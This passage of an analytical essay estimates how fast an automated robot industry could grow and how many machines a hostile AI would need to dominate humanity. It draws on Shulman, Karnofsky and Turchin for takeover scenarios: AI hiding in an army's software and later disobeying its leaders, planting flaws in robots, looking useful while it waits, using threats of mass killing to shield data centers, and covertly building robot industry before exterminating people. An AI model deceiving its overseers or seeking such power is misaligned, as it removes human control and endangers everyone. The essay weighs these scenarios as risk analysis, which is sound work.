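All these calculations assume today's production methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster the economy could grow if it adapted existing methods to robots. Automated firms wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or cabs for drivers. They would also do better with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, total output grows about a billion-fold during the life of a 30-year machine, so it makes little sense to use extra steel now to make the machine last. With these and other changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, and much less sure how far firms could cut the cost of equipment.

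Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If new equipment takes a time d to start work, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gd)

where a is the growth rate without the delay. Suppose the delay is three months. An industry that would otherwise double in 10.4 months then needs 12.3 months, which is a modest loss. One that would otherwise double in 25 days needs 66 days. Making the machines more productive would help the second industry much less than getting them into service sooner.

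Practice might speed up growth as well. An experience curve shows how the cost of a product falls as the total number ever made rises. If robots and the rest of the industry cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Forethought collected estimates of how many times that total must double before the cost halves. The estimates are 1 to 10 doublings for chemicals, 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 3 for the economy as a whole, and 0.2 for computer chips under Moore's law. The investment firm ARK Invest estimated 1 for robots but published no raw data. Forethought thinks the robot stock will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

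Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first four doublings then take 12, 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. If the pattern never stopped, the times would add up to 4.85 years, after which there would be infinitely many machines. The pattern must break down somewhere, but the experience curves don't show where.

It is also unclear whether the curves apply to a whole industry. Forethought notes that the figures for the whole economy and for Moore's law count research spending instead of units produced, so they carry over only if research grows along with the robots. History also gives reason for doubt, since Binder finds that the fastest rate at which the US economy could reproduce itself has more than halved since 1947. Over that period, firms replaced workers with machinery, which raised both output per worker and the capital needed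 per unit of output. If labor became almost free, engineers would try to save capital instead, but nobody knows how quickly they would succeed.

### Rats, fruit flies and very small machines

Forethought uses biology to estimate how fast growth could become. In good conditions, a rat population can double in about six weeks and a fruit fly population in days. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Forethought therefore suggests that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on the shortest doubling time for machines.

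Rats show that a complicated body with a brain can reproduce within weeks. But a rat eats food that other organisms have made, and it produces only more rats. Self-reproducing machines would also have to make steel, chips and power stations. Forethought acknowledges a related problem with fruit flies, which is that nobody can program a fly's brain like a computer.

Forethought also checks whether the machines would run out of energy before reaching such speeds. It calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, about a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. Extending the experience curves over that billion-fold increase gives a final doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. Robots couldn't build copies of themselves in less than a second, so the curves can't be reliable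 that far out.

Making the machines smaller is a more concrete way to speed them up. An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a self-reproducing machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. The estimate assumes that most industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, although ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The products would also weigh 125 times less, so the shop would eventually have to build larger machines to make anything of ordinary size. Drexler's molecular replicator would be much smaller still and would copy itself in 17 minutes. Nobody has built either machine, whereas the one-year estimate is based on existing factories.

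### How long to match the human population?

There are about 8.2 billion people. A population of 16,000 machines would have to grow 512,500-fold to match them, which takes about 19 doublings. A population of 10 million would have to grow 820-fold, which takes about 10.

| Doubling time | From 16,000 machines | From 10 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 38 years | 20 years |
| One year | 19 years | 10 years |
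| Six months | 9.5 years | 5 years |
| One month | 1.6 years | 10 months |
| One year at first, with the growth rate doubling every three doublings | 4.8 years | 4.4 years |
| The same acceleration, but never faster than four months | 8 years | 5 years |

Starting with 10 million machines instead of 16,000 saves nine years if the doubling time is one year, but only nine months if it is one month. If growth accelerates without limit, the larger start saves only about five months, but the nineteenth doubling then takes less than six days, which is much faster than rats breed. Binder's range of doubling times for existing methods starts at four months. If the doubling time can't fall below that, 16,000 machines need eight years.

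For a while, the number of robots can also grow faster than the industry that makes them. In Binder's model of the transition, existing industry turns to making robots, and their number passes 20 million in about four years, while electricity output rises only about fourfold. If the number started at 16,000, it would double roughly every five months. A machine side that controlled 16,000 robots but no factories would have to capture or build an industry before it could start making more robots.

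## What would hold production back?

Even with unlimited money, an industry takes time to build, because factories take months or years to finish, a few robot parts are scarce, and the electricity supply grows slowly. These early limits matter most in a war lasting a few years. Minerals and energy would eventually cap the number of machines, but only after far more growth than a short war allows.

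Limits on production come in three kinds. A delay postpones the start of growth, a rate limit lengthens the doubling time, and a ceiling caps the final number. Suppose that 10 million machines would otherwise double every year:

| Limit | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 million | 10.2 billion |
| Growth starts a year late | 40 million | 5.1 billion |
| Doubling takes two years instead of one | 28 million | 320 million |
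| Ceiling of 1 billion machines | 80 million | 1 billion |

The ceiling would not affect a three-year war, because the machines would need 6.6 years to reach it. An error in estimating the ceiling also has a limited effect, because a ceiling ten times higher allows only 3.3 more doublings.

### What robot makers produce now

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories. They mostly set aside robots building robots, which they expect to speed up production only after the first few waves. Their figures therefore describe what people could build without a self-reproducing industry.

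| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière are least confident in the figure for humanoids. Growing from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

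Humanoid shipments have kept up most of that pace in 2026. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, about as many as Epoch's estimate for the whole of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects more than 50,000 for the year, which would mean that shipments are doubling about every seven months. Most of the extra robots greet and guide people in places like theme parks and shops. Humanoids in factories and warehouses are still mainly being tested.

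### Building the factories

Building new factories would delay production. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and most Western countries need two years or more. Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months, so a country with a large car industry could avoid much of the wait.

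In a self-reproducing industry, this delay would also limit the rate of growth, because each generation of factories has to be working before it can build the next. By the delay formula given earlier, an industry that would double in one year if new factories started work at once would take 17 months to double if each factory took nine months to build, and two years if each took two years to build. Binder assumes that buildings take six months, which matches the best Chinese performance, so his growth rates would be too high for an industry that built at Western speed.

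Building the factories would be less difficult. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build the plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. But the calculation assumes a level of productivity that no humanoid factory has yet shown. Agility Robotics, an American company, has a plant that makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and the calculation assumes that the same floor space could produce about 6,000. This is reasonable, because car plants make a similar number of vehicles for their size.

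### Reducers

The scarcest robot part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between an electric motor and a joint. It converts the motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit joints that carry heavy loads, and about 2 million cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. Epoch's standard humanoid uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so either supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other machines used any. That is roughly 30 times the output of 2025, or five doublings. Elaborate hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators (motor-driven joints) in each hand, and designs like that could triple the number of reducers per robot.

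Epoch's ceiling limits how many robots can be made in a year, not the total number. If it never rose, makers would need 20 years to produce 10 million humanoids. It will probably rise, because reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometers, not nanometers, and they don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. The reducer shortage would therefore mostly delay production.

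But extra reducers alone wouldn't be enough for 10 million humanoids a year. Present output of torque sensors and precise position encoders would supply only 1.25 million humanoids, the various screws that move the limbs 1.5 to 2.5 million, and servo motors about 4.5 million. Suppliers would have to increase output of all these parts at the same time. Some of the figures are probably too low, since makers publish little about their output. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that robot makers could use many times more without running short.

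### How fast output has grown in wartime

Denain and Rivière also looked at cases where war suddenly raised demand for a product. The table gives their figures for the factor by which output grew each year, with the doubling time implied by the faster rate. FPV ("first-person view") drones are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after |
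|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

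Excluding rubber and drones, the yearly multiple after the shock was 1.4 to 2.2 times what it had been before. If a surge in demand had the same effect on robots, output of quadrupeds would double every five to eight months, and output of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

These cases show that output of a weapon can multiply every year for several years, but they are weaker evidence about how fast a whole industrial economy can grow. The United States built tanks quickly because it already had car plants, machine tools and trained workers it could switch to making them. Its steel output grew far more slowly than 4.5-fold a year. Once a country has no more plants to convert, it can expand production only as fast as it builds new ones.

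Rubber is a closer comparison for a machine industry that has to start from scratch. American producers began with almost nothing, so early growth was very fast in percentage terms, but even with massive government funding they took four years to build the industry. Drone makers, by contrast, began in small workshops, with no conventional factories, and reached more than 2 million drones a year. Production near the front probably grew much faster than it did worldwide, where the multiple was low. A side that needed machines quickly would do better with drones than with humanoids.

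### What the world could make by 2030

Suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière give these ranges for yearly output three years later:

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | more than 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | more than 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

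Applying the wartime growth rates directly would give 10 to 30 million humanoids. The table's estimate is lower because building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of full production, and because reducers might still run short.

Denain and Rivière expect humanoid output to be about 200,000 a year when the surge begins. Output would have to double every six to eight months to reach 5 to 10 million a year in three years, with people running every factory. Without a surge, growth would probably be much slower. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030.

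### Chips

The machines would also need chips to run the AI that controls them, and very few firms make the best ones. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory has been scarcer since then, and Epoch reports that the shortage will probably last through 2027.

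The supply of AI computing power has still grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. The figure for agents is higher because it also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The number of AI workers can therefore grow faster than raw computing power.

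Chip supply limits how fast production can grow, but so far the limit has been fairly loose. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts TSMC's packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Even while packaging was the bottleneck in AI chip supply, TSMC doubled its capacity about every 11 months, slightly faster than the one-year doubling time Binder estimates for an automated economy. But this was in peacetime, with TSMC's own engineers and open trade.

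### Electricity

Electricity is a tighter limit on how fast production can grow. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (2026) reports that the world used 28,200 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects it to use 33,600 in 2030. At that pace, electricity use doubles in about 20 years. The IEA is forecasting demand, and utilities could expand faster for a customer willing to pay, but even in Binder's model the first doubling takes about four years.

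Electricity demand from a single use can grow much faster than total demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the capacity of 93 large AI sites grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts. At full capacity, they would use only about half a per cent of the world's electricity. All data centers together used 485 TWh in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency now expects them to use about 1,000 TWh by 2030, and would expect more if packaging, memory and power equipment weren't so scarce.

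Power equipment also takes time to build and connect. TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* (2026) says renewable projects usually take one to five years, and transmission lines three to five times as long. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also includes gas turbines and transformers in its timeline of bottlenecks. Some American data center developers plan to burn gas on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. For a reliable supply, they need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they use. They also have to compete for turbines, and turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025.

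Running the robots would take little power at first. Forethought assumed 100 watts per robot, so 10 million robots would need only one gigawatt. A robot population as large as the human one would use about a quarter of the world's present electricity. At 500 watts per robot, that population would use 27 per cent more electricity than the world now generates. These figures exclude the power used by the factories, mines and data centers that support the robots.

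### Minerals, oil and magnets

Minerals would eventually limit production, but probably only at a very high level. Binder argues that the Earth has enough for economies far larger than today's, and that costlier ore would slow growth only a little because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. If mining became ten times as expensive, it would take up only about another 9 per cent of what the economy now produces.

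Oil is the exception, because Binder expects the cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and natural gas would last much longer, and he thinks damage to the climate would limit their use before scarcity did. He estimates that, at today's production costs, an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. The limited supply of oil would therefore slow such an economy's growth but not stop it. The machine side in a war might give less weight to the climate and keep burning coal.

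Binder's point about mining holds as long as a buyer can get more of a mineral by paying more, but it is less reassuring when a supplier stops selling. The motors in most robots contain magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Saur Energy's *Top 5 Major Takeaways From IEA World Energy Outlook 2025* reports that when China restricted exports of some of these magnets, car makers in the United States and Europe had to reduce output or close plants for a time. The magnets are a tiny part of the cost of a car, but the car won't run without them. The IEA calculated that losing 10 per cent of magnet exports could affect either almost 1 million industrial motors or the construction of more than 650 of the largest AI data centers.

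Humanoid robots need more magnets than most machines. CursDeGuvernare's *Războiul roboților humanoizi* (2026) estimates about 4.5 kilograms per robot, spread over some 30 motors, but the article promotes a company that wants to sell magnets. Motors that run hot also need small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, which keep the magnets from weakening. China has required export licences for both since April 2025, and within weeks Elon Musk told investors that the rules had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

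Magnets are one case among many. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* found that one country leads the refining of 19 of 20 minerals important for energy, with an average market share of about 70 per cent. Chips depend on some of the same minerals. When China widened its rare-earth controls in October 2025 to products with even trace Chinese content, Baskaran (2025) warned in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* of risks to semiconductor supply as well as to weapons.

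Losing a supplier delays production but doesn't cap the final number of robots. Other countries have rare earths, and engineers can design motors without permanent magnets, though such motors tend to be heavier for the same force. But new mines, refineries and designs all take time.

### What a war would change

War would tighten the limits on production that depend on trade. One country now makes most of the robots, and another has most of the computing power. Chinese firms accounted for 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10 per cent in China. A machine side that controlled only one of these countries would be short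 of either robots or computing power. If it controlled both, it could keep moving goods between them as long as its ships got through.

Governments are already restricting trade in robots and their parts. The United States tightened its rules on some foreign robots in July 2026, and from 29 December Chinese firms will need licences to export advanced humanoids and certain robot joints. Citi analysts quoted in The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) expect no immediate effect on China's own supply chain. Buyers elsewhere would pay much more without Chinese parts. The actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from other countries, according to Morgan Stanley figures in UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). A machine side could afford the higher price,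 but these figures don't show how many sets the other countries could make.

Chips would be harder to replace, because no other company could quickly match TSMC's output. If TSMC's plants stopped, AI systems would keep running on the chips they already had, and better software might get more work out of them.

The United States took four years to replace its natural rubber with synthetic rubber after Japan captured the plantations that supplied most of it. If a machine industry that doubled every year lost an essential part, it might also need four years to replace it. With no stockpile and no growth in the meantime, the industry would end up one-sixteenth the size it would otherwise have reached.

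War would also disrupt fuel supplies. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East disrupted natural gas markets and raised the cost of generating power in many regions.

Other limits would loosen, because a side at war can take over what civilians now use. Data centers use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity. Diverting a tenth of everyone else's electricity to them would add nearly six times what they use today, wherever power lines could carry it. A wartime authority could also override local objections and move its own turbine orders to the front of the queue.

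The gains from diverting chip production would be uneven. The four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. Diverting the rest from phones and computers would give them about nine times as many wafers. But those firms already use about 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging and nearly all of the fast memory, so most of the extra processors would have to go into less capable chips.

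The economy as a whole has the same problem. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, but much of that is services such as haircuts and restaurant meals, which can't be used to build factories.

Diverting civilian factories, such as switching a car plant to making robots, also gives only a one-time boost. Shortages of parts such as chips or magnets hold up production until somebody finds a replacement. Production could therefore grow quickly in the first year or two of a war, while plants are converting and stockpiles last, and then slow sharply.

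## How many machines would it take to dominate people, and could they exist before the war?

Controlling the whole human population by force might take between 18 million and 164 million machines, judging by how many soldiers and police past occupations used. Matching people one for one would take 8.2 billion, fifty times the higher figure. No force of that size exists today, but people might build one before any war began, and then the speed of wartime production would hardly matter. The number needed would depend on how many people helped the machines and whether all the machines were on the same side.

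### Counting copies

A copy of an AI program can plan, write and persuade, but it needs a body to guard a power station or search a house. Karnofsky's 2022 argument on Cold Takes was about copies. He assumed that somebody would train a human-level system around 2036 using 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. Each copy could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, and the copies could earn money to rent hardware for more of themselves.

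A reader asked how a developer that had spent its whole budget on training could afford to run any copies. Karnofsky replied that once the system had proved valuable, somebody would probably pay as much again to run it. His figure could also be too low, because if training took only four months, the same chips could run about 950 million copies at once.

Later estimates started from real hardware. *Counting AGIs* quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the computers used for training in about 2027 could run millions of copies of a powerful model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. That would equal the working time of at least tens of millions of people.

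For Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, researchers tried to count the workers that OpenAI's chips could already run in 2025. The answer depended heavily on what they counted as a worker:

| What counts as one worker | Workers on OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|
| The computing power of a human brain | about 100,000 |
| The text GPT-5 generates to do eight hours of a programmer's tasks | 2.4–24 million |
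| The text equivalent of eight hours of human thought | 80 million |

Combining the second and third methods, they settled on 7 million, with a 90 per cent range of 400,000 to about 300 million. Karnofsky's method, which is closest to the first, gives about 1.2 million with his lower estimate of the cost of running a copy. All these figures cover only the tasks that AI could do at the time.

There will soon be far more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) at once using the most capable models, or billions using efficient open ones. An agent can work 168 hours a week, so even 33 million could put in as many hours as 139 million people with 40-hour jobs. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, caution that the chips may sit unused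 until someone builds the data centers.

So hardware shipped by 2027 could run between a tenth and a half as many copies as Karnofsky expected in 2036. This comparison overstates the machines' strength, because Karnofsky assumed that the copies could do any remote job and that they all belonged to whoever had trained the system. Many companies and governments will share the chips shipped by 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

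Still, a shortage of copies is unlikely to stop the machine side. If the capacity to run agents kept growing at the rate Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it would double about every five and a half months.

### Why copies remain exposed

Even if a hostile AI controlled all the software on a server, people could still blow it up. Shulman told Patel that large data centers are easy to identify, which makes the earliest stage of a takeover the most dangerous for the machines.

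Copies of an AI model could survive on hidden hard disks, but they can't do anything until chips run them. Shulman's example was a model that takes up 80 terabytes. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the model would take 500 to 1,000 chips. AI developers can compress some of a large model's skills into a smaller model, which might be able to steer a vehicle but lacks other abilities. If people destroyed the big data centers, the AI systems that survived elsewhere would be far fewer or far less capable.

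Karnofsky thinks the threat of shutdown would hinder the machines but not stop them. They could use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent property and servers for them. A fairly small site could house a very large number of copies, and if it had enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now. Shulman similarly suggested that people might leave the data centers alone if the machines could credibly threaten mass killing.

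Copies might therefore be able to protect themselves before they had robots. But each of these defenses would depend on human helpers, a defended site or a weapon, all of which are outside the computer. If the helpers changed sides or the threat failed, people could still cut the power.

### Twenty per thousand

Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argued that the number of people needed to control a population depends mainly on the population's size, because most of an occupying force guards and controls ordinary people instead of chasing guerrillas. He counted soldiers and police together. The last column below applies his ratios to the whole world.

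| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Same ratio for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany after the Second World War | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 47 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 54 million |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 164 million |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | about 20 | 164 million |

People often cite 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants as Quinlivan's rule. In his 2003 update for the invasion of Iraq, he used it to calculate that 25 million Iraqis would require 500,000 foreign troops, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016). But his original article supports the rule only weakly. Only two of its cases reach 20, and he called the evidence from the cases "suggestive rather than definitive". He also wrote that having enough troops is necessary for success but doesn't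 guarantee it.

Quinlivan's ratio for Malaya leaves out a part-time Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or on duty. Including them raises the ratio to 58 per 1,000 people, which would mean 478 million machines for the world.

Other researchers think planners should count insurgents instead of inhabitants. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios* describes an analysis of 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War, in which governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. Smaller forces sometimes won too. Ten machines per insurgent worldwide would mean 164 million machines if one person in 500 fought back, 820 million if one in 100 did, and about 16 million if one in 5,000 did. Nobody can know that fraction in advance, and the machines' own conduct would affect it.

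Both rules describe human forces. A robot that worked day and night might replace three people on eight-hour shifts, which would cut 164 million to about 55 million, plus however many were under repair. It also wouldn't need to go home after a six-month tour. But a police officer has to understand a neighborhood and notice when somebody is lying, and a robot that was bad at this might not replace even one officer.

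The machines might not have to occupy everywhere at once. At 20 machines per 1,000 people, a force of 10 million could hold 500 million people, more than the population of the European Union. If the machines could then get some of those people to work as police and in factories, most of the force could move on. Otherwise it would have to stay. Quinlivan thought many countries were already too big for outside forces to stabilize.

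### How long would it take to build that many?

A population of 10 million machines would need about four doublings to reach 164 million, and almost ten to match the human population. A population of 16,000 would need about 13 and 19 doublings, respectively. If the population doubles every year, the machines would therefore reach the number needed for control almost six years before they matched the human population.

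Human manufacturers could make the machines before the war. Suppose that a surge in demand brought output to 10 million humanoids a year by 2030, the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range. If output then doubled every year, the total would pass 18 million in 2031 and 164 million early in 2034, ignoring those that wore out. If output stayed at 10 million a year, reaching 164 million would take more than 16 years, and without the surge in demand it would take much longer.

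Drones could reach such numbers sooner, because manufacturers already produce millions a year. They can watch and attack people, but they are poor at searching buildings or taking prisoners, so they would replace only some of the force in Quinlivan's table.

### Conquest with local allies

All these calculations assume that machines provide the whole force, but conquerors have seldom fought without local allies. Shulman reminded Patel that very small bands of Spaniards helped overthrow the Aztec empire in the sixteenth century. Their weapons let them win local battles, and peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them. Most of the army that defeated the Aztecs was local, and the Spaniards later subjugated their allies too. Patel added that the East India Company expanded across India by backing some kingdoms against others.

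The Spaniards' success shows that people may help a dangerous newcomer defeat a rival they already hate, even if the newcomer will eventually rule them all. It doesn't show that a few hundred well-armed outsiders can defeat an empire by themselves, since smallpox was also killing large numbers of Aztecs during the war.

Shulman thinks machines could find allies in the same way, by offering advanced technology to countries that were falling behind and by threatening those that refused. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help AI build a robot army. Shulman answered that each government would know that another might accept the offer. He added that the machines would probably need fewer allies than the Spaniards did, because they could make each ally's forces more effective.

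Allies would also supply police. Of the 111,000 full-time security personnel in Malaya, 71,000 were police and special constables. The United Nations mission in Cambodia in the early 1990s had only 2.2 security personnel per 1,000 people, but it also supervised about 60,000 Cambodian police, and including them raises the ratio to almost nine per 1,000. If governments surrendered and their police continued to obey orders, the machines might need to provide only a small part of the security force, though those police might rebel if they saw a chance.

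### Would surveillance defeat an insurgency?

The best historical evidence against machines being able to dominate people comes from wars in which poorly equipped insurgents outlasted much stronger armies. Patel mentioned the Viet Cong and the Taliban, who fought the United States with old weapons and won.

Shulman thinks both wars are weaker evidence than they seem. American forces could destroy any fixed position, but within legal, ethical and political limits they could not stop people from attacking one another in villages and streets. He thinks machines could stop such attacks because they would have enough intelligent labor to analyze the sound and video from billions of smartphones. He said that if people had to carry a device that could kill them by remote control, any rebellion would end as soon as it began.

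If 33 to 171 million agents did nothing but watch people, each would have to follow between 48 and 250 of them. With billions of cheaper agents, there could be one for every few people.

But a system that watches everybody will suspect a lot of innocent people. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a rebel, and the system judges 99 per cent of rebels and 99 per cent of everyone else correctly. It would flag about 8 million rebels and 82 million innocent people. With 10 million robots, each would have nine suspects to visit. A ruthless machine side might punish them all, but then obeying would no longer keep people safe, and more of them would have reason to rebel. Better information would reduce the error, and AI systems could question suspects before sending a robot.

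The watchers also need working phones, networks and electricity. War damages all three, and a rebel can leave the phone at home. Shulman expects satellites and other sensors to find people who aren't carrying a device, but finding them is easier in a desert than in a city or under forest cover. The remote-control devices would prevent rebellion only after the machines had fitted them to billions of people, which would require bodies or human helpers.

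The Punjab campaign is a useful test of whether ignoring legal and ethical limits reduces the force needed, because human rights groups accused the security forces there of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Quinlivan observed that even this harsh campaign required a large force, about 115,000 for 20 million people. That was much less than 20 per 1,000, so brutality may have reduced the number needed. The Punjab police had nothing like the surveillance that Shulman describes, which nobody has tested against a large armed rebellion.

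The Americans could leave Vietnam and Afghanistan, which is a better reason to doubt that insurgents would outlast machines in the same way. Insurgents there only had to keep fighting until the Americans decided that the war wasn't worth continuing. Machines whose factories and data centers were spread across the planet would have nowhere to withdraw to, so human insurgents would have to defeat them or make them accept a settlement. The insurgents' best chance might be to damage the industry that the machines depend on.

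### If people build the army first

In the scenario Shulman considers simplest, people build the robots themselves. Rival powers distrust one another, and each fears the others will gain an overwhelming advantage from AI. The leading country is a year or two ahead, so at first it can put off building an automated army, but it decides to build one when its rivals begin to catch up. Robots expand its industry, which then produces weapons quickly. Its leaders believe they control all of this, but hostile AI already controls the software. Shulman told Patel that the takeover might then consist of a largely automated military not obeying an order from its leaders.

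In this case, the machines would start with the whole army that people had already built, so it wouldn't matter much whether they could double their numbers in one year or five. Hostile AI would only have to keep looking useful, and wouldn't need to hide any factories. Shulman said that even a country that never built an automated army would be in danger if AI ran its factories, because whoever controlled the factories could make weapons.

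Patel objected that nobody would be so naive as to give one AI system access to every robot. Shulman answered that AI would have helped to design the robots and their software, and could have left weaknesses in all of them. That is a demanding assumption, because it requires the same hidden fault, or a set of faults that worked together, in equipment that rival armies bought from different makers and tested because they distrusted one another. If only one country's army changed sides, the other armies would still be under human control, and that country might be smaller than its enemies.

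Waiting has risks for the machines too. Shulman acknowledged that people might discover the plot, or a newer generation of AI might replace the machines before they could act. While they waited, the machines would have to keep producing work that people judged good, including plans for stopping a machine rebellion. He thought no human conspiracy had faced such a difficult requirement.

### Extermination and displacement

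Machines would need a different kind of force to kill everyone. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, argues that they would first need robotic infrastructure that could run without people. Otherwise, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity supply.

Turchin imagines AI taking over one country through human figureheads and then secretly building robots there that build more robots. He thinks chip plants would be the hardest part and guesses the whole process might take about a year. The infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy before the machines attacked anyone.

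The one-year estimate looks much too short. A country with a tenth of the world's production would need 3.3 doublings to reach the size of the whole world economy. Even if it already had the right mix of factories and doubled its production every year, this would take more than three years. Turchin admits that the expansion would be difficult to hide. Satellites, trading partners and anyone nearby could detect the steel, electricity and construction workers it needed.

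Readers questioned whether machines would need so much industry. One suggested that after a catastrophe a clever AI could start with a single robot, a room of equipment and some solar panels, and build the rest from scrap. Others thought the robot would wear out before it could make new chips, or that each robot built from salvaged parts would be clumsier than the last. Turchin agreed that a single robot would probably fail and that 1,000 robots from an abandoned factory would have a better chance. Rooftop solar panels can last 25 to 30 years, so chips would probably run out before electricity did. If salvage works, the machines could attack with a much smaller industry than Turchin thinks they need, but their survival would depend on salvage.

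Another reader thought that machines could displace people without secrecy or war. Companies would willingly buy data centers maintained by robots, and people would help with whatever the robots couldn't yet do. In time the robot economy would outgrow the human one and outbid it for land, security guards, media influence and lobbyists. People would be in the position of English villagers whose landlords enclosed the common fields, and there might never be a moment when anyone thought to fight.

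This is a reason to doubt that dominating people requires any particular number of robot soldiers. But the argument depends on people continuing to enforce the machines' property rights. Parliament and the courts protected English landlords, and robot owners would need similar protection unless they had a private army. An alarmed government could tax or seize the robot economy. Another reader thought that governments would find this harder every year, as they and their voters came to depend on AI. If war came after decades of such growth, the machines would already have most of the world's industry when it began.

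### Would the machines act together?

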